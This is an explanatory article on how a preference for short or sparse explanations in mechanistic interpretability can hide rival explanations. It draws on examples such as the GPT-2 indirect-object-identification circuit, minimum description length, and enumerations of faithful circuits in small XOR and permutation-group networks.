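# Parsimony pressure in interpretability: how the preference for simple explanations can hide rival ones

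## What interpretability tools explain, and what a rival explanation is

In interpretability research, parsimony pressure is any rule, penalty or habit that favours the shorter or sparser of the available explanations of a neural network. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch looks inside the network for the computation behind a behaviour. Nearly all the explanations it produces are far smaller than the network, such as a few dozen components, a handful of active features or a one-sentence description, because an explanation as long as the network would do little to help the reader understand it. But if several short explanations fit equally well and a preference for brevity leaves only one, readers will probably assume that one is the mechanism.

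The phrase "parsimony pressure" comes from genetic programming, where programs evolve by variation and selection. The experimenter lowers each program's score according to its size. In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) call this perhaps the simplest and most frequently used way to stop programs from bloating.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. These numbers, and all the others that the network computes between input and output, are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running list at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Components read from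 the stream and add their own output back to it. Attention heads mostly move information between positions: a head working at one word computes a weight for each word it can see and copies something over from the words with high weights. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, and often transform features or retrieve stored facts. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer ℓ is

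h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have written to it. Follow the formula back to the first layer and the final state is the input plus a long sum, with one term for everything that any component wrote. The network then converts this state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Because the contributions add up, researchers can draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another's input. Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph, so a node can be a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or one head at one position in the sentence.

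### The IOI task

The standard worked example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it with the IOI task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, the usual measure, is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, and it averaged 3.56.

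A short algorithm is enough for the task. It finds all the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit carries out this algorithm. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a behaviour. Theirs has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which correspond to the steps of the algorithm. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output.

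They found these heads by ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with something uninformative. Overwriting with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an average level of activity, so the team used each head's average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the duplicated name. Patching overwrites an activation with the value it takes on one particular other input. In path patching, a variant, the new value travels only along chosen connections, so a researcher can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Patching the direct route to the output showed that three heads in the last few layers, the name movers, did most to raise the logit difference. The team then worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones it had already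 found.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The gap in logit difference between this circuit and the full model was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Minimality means that an explanation has no parts a researcher could remove without loss. All 26 heads passed a version of this test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

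When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have broken the task. Other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over a job that they do not normally do. The team therefore added a third criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their own circuit does badly on the hardest version of this test. An optimised search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

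They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It missed the model's logit difference by 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a causal analysis can identify a real pathway but leave it unclear whether that pathway is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

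### An algorithm and a place

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask an explanation to give both *what* the algorithm is and *where* in the network's computation it happens, so a list of heads or a three-step recipe alone is only half an explanation. Formally, their explanation is a pair (S, τ), where S is the circuit and τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables. For instance, τ might count certain activation values of a neuron as "yes" and others as "no".

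For a translation to be acceptable, letting the network compute one step and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then letting the algorithm take the step. Causal abstraction, a related and stricter idea, applies this comparison to interventions. If a researcher changes something in the network and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, the effects should match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a system to implement a computation.

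*Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes how an algorithm maps onto a network. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a cluster of the network's variables, and the remaining network variables go into a separate cell that maps to nothing. The framework therefore allows an explanation to omit parts of the network, and an omission is not in itself a defect. It also defines the most common test, the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, holds some internal variables at the values they would take on another input, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction for the same swap.

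The IOI study used such swaps to decide between two explanations of the duplicate token heads. These heads might pass on *which* name is repeated or *where* it first occurs. Either message would let later heads avoid John, so the two explanations look equally good from outside the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads, and of a related group called induction heads, with output from other sentences. Changing the position signal cut the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads mainly pass on a position.

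### When two explanations are rivals

Two explanations can differ without competing. Suppose one engineer says that a program sorts a list of numbers, and a colleague says that it runs bubble sort, which sweeps through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until no swaps are needed. They agree, but the colleague gives more detail. *Causal Abstraction* similarly treats bubble sort as one process with descriptions at two levels. If a third engineer says that the program runs merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, that contradicts the colleague's explanation, even though both explanations predict the right output for every list.

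Two explanations are rivals if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but cannot both be the whole account. Méloux and colleagues define incompatible explanations in much the same way, as two explanations that share a goal and a way of simplifying but either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The words "whole account" are needed for explanations that differ about location. If two researchers find the IOI algorithm in different sets of heads, both may have found something real, but their findings can't both be the whole account of how the model does the task. By this standard, the small IOI circuit and the 26-head one are also rivals, even though the first lies inside the second, because only the larger one includes the backup heads as part of the mechanism.

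Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that complex systems have no single correct decomposition. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic event or explain it in terms of ion channels, and neither level is more real. That seems right, and it means that not every difference in description is a conflict. But bubble sort and merge sort are still rival explanations, because once a researcher has chosen a level to suit their purposes, the system constrains the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which also leaves room for pluralism, makes this point in statistical terms. Once the questions an explanation must answer, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error are fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. That problem may still have more than one solution.

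### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

Non-identifiability is the situation in which the chosen criteria accept several rival explanations equally. It can arise in two ways.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to separate the candidate explanations. If a researcher tests GPT-2 small only on sentences that begin "When Mary and John", with John as the giver, then "output the name that occurs once" and "output the first name in the sentence" both fit every result. More sentences of the same pattern would not separate the two rules, but one that begins "When John and Mary", with John still the giver, would. Where better evidence is hard to get, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes narrowing the admissible explanations beforehand, for example by limiting their complexity. Statisticians often use parsimony this way, and it is reasonable, but it can favor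 the wrong explanation. In this example, "output the first name" is arguably the shorter rule, and it gives the wrong answer when John comes first.

In overdetermination, the network really does contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through about the smallest possible case. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. So Y always equals X. Now test circuits by setting everything outside them to 0:

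| Circuit kept | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | none |
| A only | X | none |
| B only | X | none |
| neither | 0 | wrong whenever X = 1 |

Three of the four candidate circuits give the right output on both possible inputs, so more data can't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are tied. Swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Worse, choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, which is the only one that describes the whole system.

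Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1. The circuit that consists of B alone doesn't include A, so it still predicts 0 and is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit that consists of A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

So the remedies differ, and the remedy for underspecification can do harm when the problem is overdetermination. Whether it does depends largely on how "minimal" is defined. Requiring the fewest components removes redundant mechanisms, but Wang and colleagues use a weaker criterion, which requires only that each component matter once some other set of components has been removed. They discuss nearly the same example, two identical circuits in parallel joined by an OR. Their criterion keeps both circuits because each matters once the other is removed.

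Real networks are more complicated than the toy case. The backup name movers become active only when the usual heads fail, possibly because training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, rewarded robustness. We also know which node to force in the toy case, but finding the interventions that separate redundant pathways is an open problem in large networks, where those pathways may depend on context.

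### Where brevity earns a reward

A preference for the short or the sparse enters interpretability work at several points:

- The size of the circuit. Of two circuits that are about equally faithful, the smaller one usually wins.
- The number of active latents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and training favours using few of them at once.
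- The length of a label, the short description in ordinary language of what a neuron, latent or attention head responds to or does.
- The choice of hypothesis to test. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing candidate algorithms, and that earlier researchers proposed a few by hand. Tests such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable, can only judge a hypothesis that somebody has thought of, and people tend to think of simple ones.
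- The single answer in the write-up. When several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set, but the usual practice is to report one.

Demonstrating that several explanations fit shows that there were rivals to miss, but researchers might have missed them even if brevity were not rewarded at these points. To show that parsimony hid a rival, one would also have to show that the rival turns up, or at least survives, when the reward for brevity is weaker.

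The IOI study includes one omission that a preference for small circuits did not cause and one that it could. The first round of path patching missed the backup name movers because they do not take over the job until the name movers are knocked out. A researcher willing to accept a circuit of any size would have missed them too. By the time there was a choice between the 26-head circuit and the smaller one, however, the backup heads were known and both circuits were faithful, so anyone who chose the smaller circuit for its size would be rejecting a rival only because it was larger.

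## The case for the simplest explanation and where it stops deciding

Choosing the smaller of two equally faithful circuits is often right, partly for a practical reason. According to research cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, so a longer explanation may be correct but fail to help its reader understand the model. That is a good reason to prefer a short explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

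The risk of overfitting is one reason to prefer simpler explanations. Suppose a researcher explains a model's answers to fifty questions with one rule and a dozen special cases. The special cases may be part of how the model works, or they may be accidents of those fifty questions. As Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, a complex hypothesis can fit the observed data very closely and still predict new data worse than a simpler one. Noise is less of a worry here than in most sciences, because a network usually computes the same output each time it gets the same input, but an explanation can still overfit the quirks of the sampled inputs.

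Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones, which makes a simple account of a trained network more plausible from the start. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this tendency by treating training as data compression. In their model, a network trained on N examples settles on the predictor p with the lowest total cost,

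L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of p's description in bits and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that p wastes by predicting imperfectly. The first term is a one-off cost, while the second grows with the data. With few examples, a crude and cheap predictor wins. With many, a more accurate predictor earns back its higher price.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether handwritten digits in coloured images were smaller or greater than 5. A network could use the digit's shape, a colour that was easy to pick up but less reliable, or a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which was highly predictive but took a lot of memorising. They estimated the description length of each clue from how much data a network needs to learn it. From this they calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch from one clue to another, and trained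 networks to check. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the data grew, networks moved from colour to shape in one setup, and from shape to watermark in the other.

So simplicity bias supports simple explanations of some networks better than others. It gives the least support where a network has seen so much data that the benefit of complicated features outweighs their added complexity, which is presumably common in large language models. Near the switching points, the trained networks used both clues at once, whereas the idealised compressor drops one. An explanation that mentioned only the stronger clue would be short and fairly accurate but incomplete.

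### From length to probability

The cost formula is a version of the minimum description length (MDL) rule. Under this rule, one picks the hypothesis H with the smallest

L(H) + L(data | H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(data | H) is the number of extra bits needed to write out the data once you know H. A vague hypothesis is short but leaves nearly all the data to write out, while one that lists the data leaves nothing to add but is as long as the data. The best choice usually lies somewhere in between.

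*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to neural networks. The network's behaviour is the data and the explanation is the hypothesis, so L(H) measures how complex the explanation is and L(data | H) measures how much correction it needs. Because researchers can inspect the entire network, they can set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, without having to trade one term off against the other. People searching for the smallest faithful circuit do roughly this.

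Any such code implies a prior probability that gives an explanation of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. If explanation A takes 100 bits, explanation B takes 103, and both fit equally well, the odds are 2^−100 to 2^−103, or 8 to 1, in A's favour. Reporting A alone then looks reasonable.

Now suppose that eight different 103-bit explanations fit as well as A does, and nothing else fits. Each has an eighth of A's weight, so together they weigh as much as A:

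8 × 2^−103 = 2^−100.

A's probability is only one half, but it is still the best single guess because each of the others has a probability of one sixteenth. A tool that reports only the shortest explanation shows A alone, just as it would if A had no rivals. If there were a ninth 103-bit explanation, A would be more likely to be wrong than right.

This situation needn't be rare, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings that could encode an explanation. But the eight count against A only if they are real rivals, not just A with a redundant clause added. Omitting them matters most when they agree with each other. If all eight include a backup mechanism that A lacks, there is an even chance that the mechanism exists, yet the tool's output omits it. In this example the preference for brevity hid the rivals, since they fit the evidence and would have appeared if the tool had listed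 every explanation within three bits of the minimum.

### How people weigh one cause against two

People also seem to treat simplicity as a sign of probability. In Lombrozo's first experiment, 48 students diagnosed a fictional alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused a different one. Among students who had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. When those who chose it had to justify their choice, 17% appealed to simplicity, 39% said that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and 39% said that it was more probable.

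The appeal to probability is sensible if all three diseases are about equally rare, because catching one is then more likely than catching two. Lombrozo's later experiments therefore tested simplicity against evidence about probability. Participants needed disproportionate evidence before they would favour two diseases over one, and some who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. However, unambiguous evidence for the complex explanation could overcome their preference for the simple one. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are connected. Among the 544 adults in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, the preference was strongest for two independent effects, modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and reversed under a third arrangement.

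Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, suggest that people ignore the causes an explanation leaves out. "Cause A" could mean that A is present, or that A is present and B and C are absent. Suppose that A alone, or B and C together, would be certain to produce the effects, and that each cause is present 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Reading | One cause | Two causes | Better supported |
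|---|---|---|---|
| Other causes left open | A: 80% | B and C: 64% | one cause, 5 to 4 |
| Other causes absent | A, not B, not C: 3.2% | B and C, not A: 12.8% | two causes, 4 to 1 |

In three studies, a total of 982 participants compared explanations that stated which causes were absent. They tended to ignore these absences, which can lead people to prefer an explanation with one cause even when one with two causes is more probable. The bias shrank when the scenario made the absences matter, for instance by making them necessary for the effects.

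These participants weren't judging neural networks, but a small circuit seems open to the same misreading. "These heads are the mechanism" is a stronger claim than "these heads contribute to the behaviour", because it implies that nothing else takes part. In a network full of redundant components, the stronger claim is often less likely to be true, and readers may well accept it on evidence that supports only the weaker one.

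### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a disagreement between two research teams. Both had studied the same algorithmic task, and they produced apparently valid explanations of the same model with mutually inconsistent mechanisms. To help researchers choose in cases like this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw up a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science:

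- The Bayesian account supplies accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observed data), precision (how firmly it commits to some outcomes over others) and prior probability.
- From Thomas Kuhn come consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. Accuracy is on his list too.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch come falsifiability and being hard to vary.
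- The nomological account adds an appeal to general laws.

Of these, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for deciding between explanations. To test the last of these, they give each explanation E the score

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) is its complexity. E counts as hard to vary if it sits on a local peak, where any small edit makes the score worse. With both terms in bits, the score is the MDL sum with its sign reversed, and it runs into the same problem with rivals. A landscape can have many peaks, so two incompatible explanations can both be hard to vary.

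Simplicity can be measured in three ways. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness measures the length of its description, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a count of entities treats a whole MLP layer and a single attention head as one item each, though a full description of the layer would usually be much longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question, so "the simplest explanation" is ambiguous until a researcher picks a measure.

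They also criticise circuit research for neglecting co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation predicts many observations together than one at a time. Researchers mostly study circuits individually and give no special credit to an explanation whose parts recur in related tasks. Choosing the shortest circuit for each task could miss the shortest account overall, because ten such circuits may be longer in total than one account built from shared parts.

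### Charging an explanation for what it leaves out

One method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find promising measures brevity and accuracy together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a model into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. A simple explanation should allow a short proof, and a faithful one should allow a guarantee close to the real accuracy. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of the model with something uninformative. The proof instead has to assume that they take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, so leaving something out of the explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy.

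Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays exponentially more attention to larger numbers, with each step up in size multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies what it attends to. The team built 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to varying degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

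| Proof | How much of the explanation it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none: it runs every possible input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | mainly the division of the model into three paths | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | all of it | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

No proof in the table beats another on both length and accuracy, so the method gives a range of reasonable trade-offs and the researcher chooses among them. But it can distinguish between explanations with the same description length. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

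The scores depend partly on the ingenuity of whoever wrote the proof. Without one algebraic refinement, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%. A larger problem is noise, the many small irregularities in the network's weights that the explanation ignores. A proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. A good explanation can therefore score badly because nobody can find a short proof that the irregularities are harmless. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it isn't yet known how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

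### Shorter in which language?

Description length depends on the language of the description. Explanations A and B were 100 and 103 bits long. If researchers adopt a shorthand for one of B's components that saves five bits, B drops to 98 bits and the odds become 4 to 1 in its favour, although nothing about the network has changed. For Kolmogorov complexity, this effect is limited, because the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But such a program would normally be far longer than three bits, so this limit is too loose to settle a close contest.

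This also weakens the argument from simplicity bias. Marty and colleagues note that their measure of length depends on the learning algorithm, which may have relevant knowledge built into it. A function is simple on their measure if a network learns it from few examples, even though a person may need a long time to describe it.

Gauderis and colleagues deal with the gap by splitting the total length in two. Representation complexity is the cost of describing a network's parts and wiring. Interpretation complexity is the cost of relating those parts to ideas that people already have. If a researcher rewrites the network in a more compact form, the explanation gets shorter overall only if

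saving in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

They call this the parsimony criterion. A rewrite could fail it by replacing parts that match human concepts with fewer, stranger ones. Gauderis and colleagues prove that every compressive rewrite passes if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. This result is useful, but choosing such a code is still difficult because it requires knowing beforehand which structures people will find easy. The criterion also compares one decomposition with another, so passing it doesn't show whether a different rewrite would have done just as well.

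Researchers who expect compression to bring understanding usually assume that the two kinds of simplicity go together. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state a version of this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds, roughly, that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well. In the strong form they can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and in the weak form most of it. The reasoning is that a network generalises by learning regularities in the world, and these make both compression and explanation possible.

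The conjecture fails if networks rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability needs something like the conjecture, but they don't argue that it is true. They also point out that compression alone doesn't make something understandable, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but hardly easier to understand. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an understandable explanation exists. There could be several, and the shortest one in a researcher's vocabulary might not be the one that best matches the network.

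### When no measure of length can decide

Two explanations can tie for simplest even when the description language is fixed. In the two-node example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, nodes A and B both copy the input and the output is "A or B", so either node alone is a minimal circuit. Because the nodes are interchangeable, any prior or penalty that ignores their names must give both circuits the same score. A language with a shorter name for A would break the tie, but only because of how the nodes happened to be named. The paper accepts simplicity and the other explanatory virtues as legitimate grounds for choosing between explanations, but because of such ties it denies that they always single one out.

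Better tests can identify the right explanation when a better penalty can't. Suppose each node in an explanation adds 10 bits to the total, and correcting each wrong prediction adds 5. On ordinary inputs, A alone takes 10 bits, B alone takes 10, and the full circuit takes 20. All three predict every output correctly, so more ordinary data won't change these totals. But when a researcher forces B to 1 while the input is 0, the explanation with A alone predicts the wrong output. After three such errors, its total is 25 bits, which is more than the full circuit's 20. Forcing A to 1 does the same to the explanation with B alone. With these tests included, the MDL rule favours the full circuit, which is the right explanation.

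More generally, if at least one candidate explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can rule out perfect fits but never add new ones. The hard part is finding tests that rule some out. Few trained networks are as symmetrical as this one, but the problem can arise without symmetry. Even in small networks trained on XOR, a two-input logic function, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

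## How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux and colleagues found these circuits by listing every candidate. Nobody can do that for a language model, so they trained small multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned a single logic gate such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

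A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could instead check whether the first input is on and the second is off, or the reverse. Both rules give the same answers for all four possible input combinations. In this study, an explanation was a set of simple gates, such as AND and OR, together with the neurons that carry them out.

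### Two orders of search

Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or pick an algorithm and then locate it in the network, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

To find circuits, the researchers took subsets of the network's neurons and connections, set everything else to zero, and ran what was left. A subset counted as a standalone circuit if it still gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they looked for a cut-off that would divide its activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron behaved like a logic gate applied to the 0s and 1s of the layer before. An interpretation passed if every neuron in the circuit had such a gate.

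They also worked in the other order, starting with a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that might hold each of its intermediate results. A mapping from formula to neurons passed only if the formula correctly predicted the network's output after every interchange intervention.

In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each and 45,543 in all. The team tried only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with a combined 159 mappings. That total includes only minimal mappings, so nested versions of the same mapping aren't counted separately.

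A second XOR network had 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations. This time the team tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth, and four of them fit. The interventions ruled out the other 52, which also give the right answer on every input, so the algorithm-first test eliminated most of the candidates but didn't narrow them to one.

### Wider networks, and networks with more to do

Méloux and colleagues found that wider networks had more explanations, although they might have had fewer if a small part of each network did all the computation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

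Some of this growth is combinatorial. The narrowest networks have 10 connections and the widest have 40, so the number of possible subsets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. But the circuit counts are too low, because the team kept the search manageable by considering only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

When networks with three neurons per hidden layer had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. This suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. Large language models divide their capacity among many tasks, so a count from a network that computes one gate may be little help in judging whether many or few explanations fit them.

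The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, which were again only three neurons wide. They found 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The task is very easy and the searched part of the network is tiny, but the result shows that the ambiguity found with logic gates can persist when the inputs are images.

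### How different are the explanations?

Méloux and colleagues regard most of the explanations they counted as incompatible. Many differ less than that suggests.

A circuit only had to work to be counted, so it could contain parts it didn't need. If a connection makes no difference to the output, a circuit passes with or without it, and the two versions count separately even though they are hardly rival explanations.

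The paper also lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from the second network. Two of its first-layer neurons are most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Each computes "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a higher one. Half of the interpretations label the first neuron "not both" and the second "neither", and the other half do the reverse. Neither labelling seems quite right, because both neurons track how many inputs are on, which an explanation made of yes-or-no variables can't express.

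Other interpretations of this circuit differ only in cases that never arise. One interprets a later neuron as computing "not both" or "neither", and another interprets it as computing just "not both". If neither input is on, then they aren't both on, so the two gates agree on every real input. They would disagree only if someone forced "not both" to 0 and "neither" to 1. The circuit-first test includes no such intervention, so it accepts both interpretations.

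Something similar happened in the algorithm-first search. All four formulas that fit the second network express the same idea, that at least one input is on but not both. Two of them are the same rule in different notation, and the other two add a redundant second check. The remaining difference is location, since either of two neurons could hold the "at least one" step. So this network does have rival explanations by the standard used here, but only a handful rather than a hundred thousand.

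The tests also do little to check whether an explanation leaves out components that matter. A circuit that can do the task alone may contribute little in the intact network, where other components are also active. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. They didn't count the circuits again under this standard, so it is unclear how many would meet it.

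### Choosing the sparsest

Méloux and colleagues considered keeping only the sparsest circuit and rejected the idea. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask why a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node. They don't report how many circuits tie for sparsest, which would have strengthened their argument. But the circuit with 24 interpretations is among the dozen sparsest in its network, so even a very small circuit can fail to determine which algorithm the network uses.

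The enumeration could find so many candidates because it gave little preference to smaller circuits. A tool that returned only the sparsest of the 59 circuits would omit the other 58 solely because of their size, even though they pass the same test. Some of the 58 just add idle parts, but the tool would also omit any real rivals among them.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that an explanation is unique. They say that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, one could accept that other explanations do so equally well.

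### One task, two complete explanations

Most researchers can't list every explanation that fits a network, so they find one, test it and publish it. Two teams did this for the same kind of small network and came to different conclusions.

The networks learned to combine permutations, which are rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 of these, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Together they form the group S5. Each network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then applies the ReLU function, which keeps the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. There are only 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check every one.

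Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with group representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). It is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

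The evidence looked strong. Their main network used two representations: the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The output patterns the algorithm predicts for them explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 logits. When the team kept only those patterns, the test loss fell by 70%. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups.

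The second step was the weak point. Chughtai and colleagues showed exactly how the neurons multiply for only one representation, the sign representation, where every matrix is +1 or −1. They expected something similar for larger matrices. About 12% of the variance in the neurons for the 4 × 4 matrices did not match anything in the algorithm, but removing it did no harm, so they treated it as a by-product. An appendix shows the network's input embeddings forming clusters that match cosets of a subgroup. The subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random, so they wrote that it was hard to say whether the clusters meant anything.

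Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) built their explanation on that pattern in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives another in the set, such as all those that leave item 1 in place. Its cosets are equal-sized blocks that divide up the whole group. With this subgroup, a typical coset contains the 24 permutations that move one particular item to one particular place.

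The worked example is a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation carries item 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first carries item 5 to some in-between place, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which place it is. The other permutation carries whatever is in some place to place 1, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place that is. The two numbers cancel only if the places match, which means item 5 ends up in place 1. So when the neuron fires, it rules out that destination. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. With enough such neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place, only the right permutation remains.

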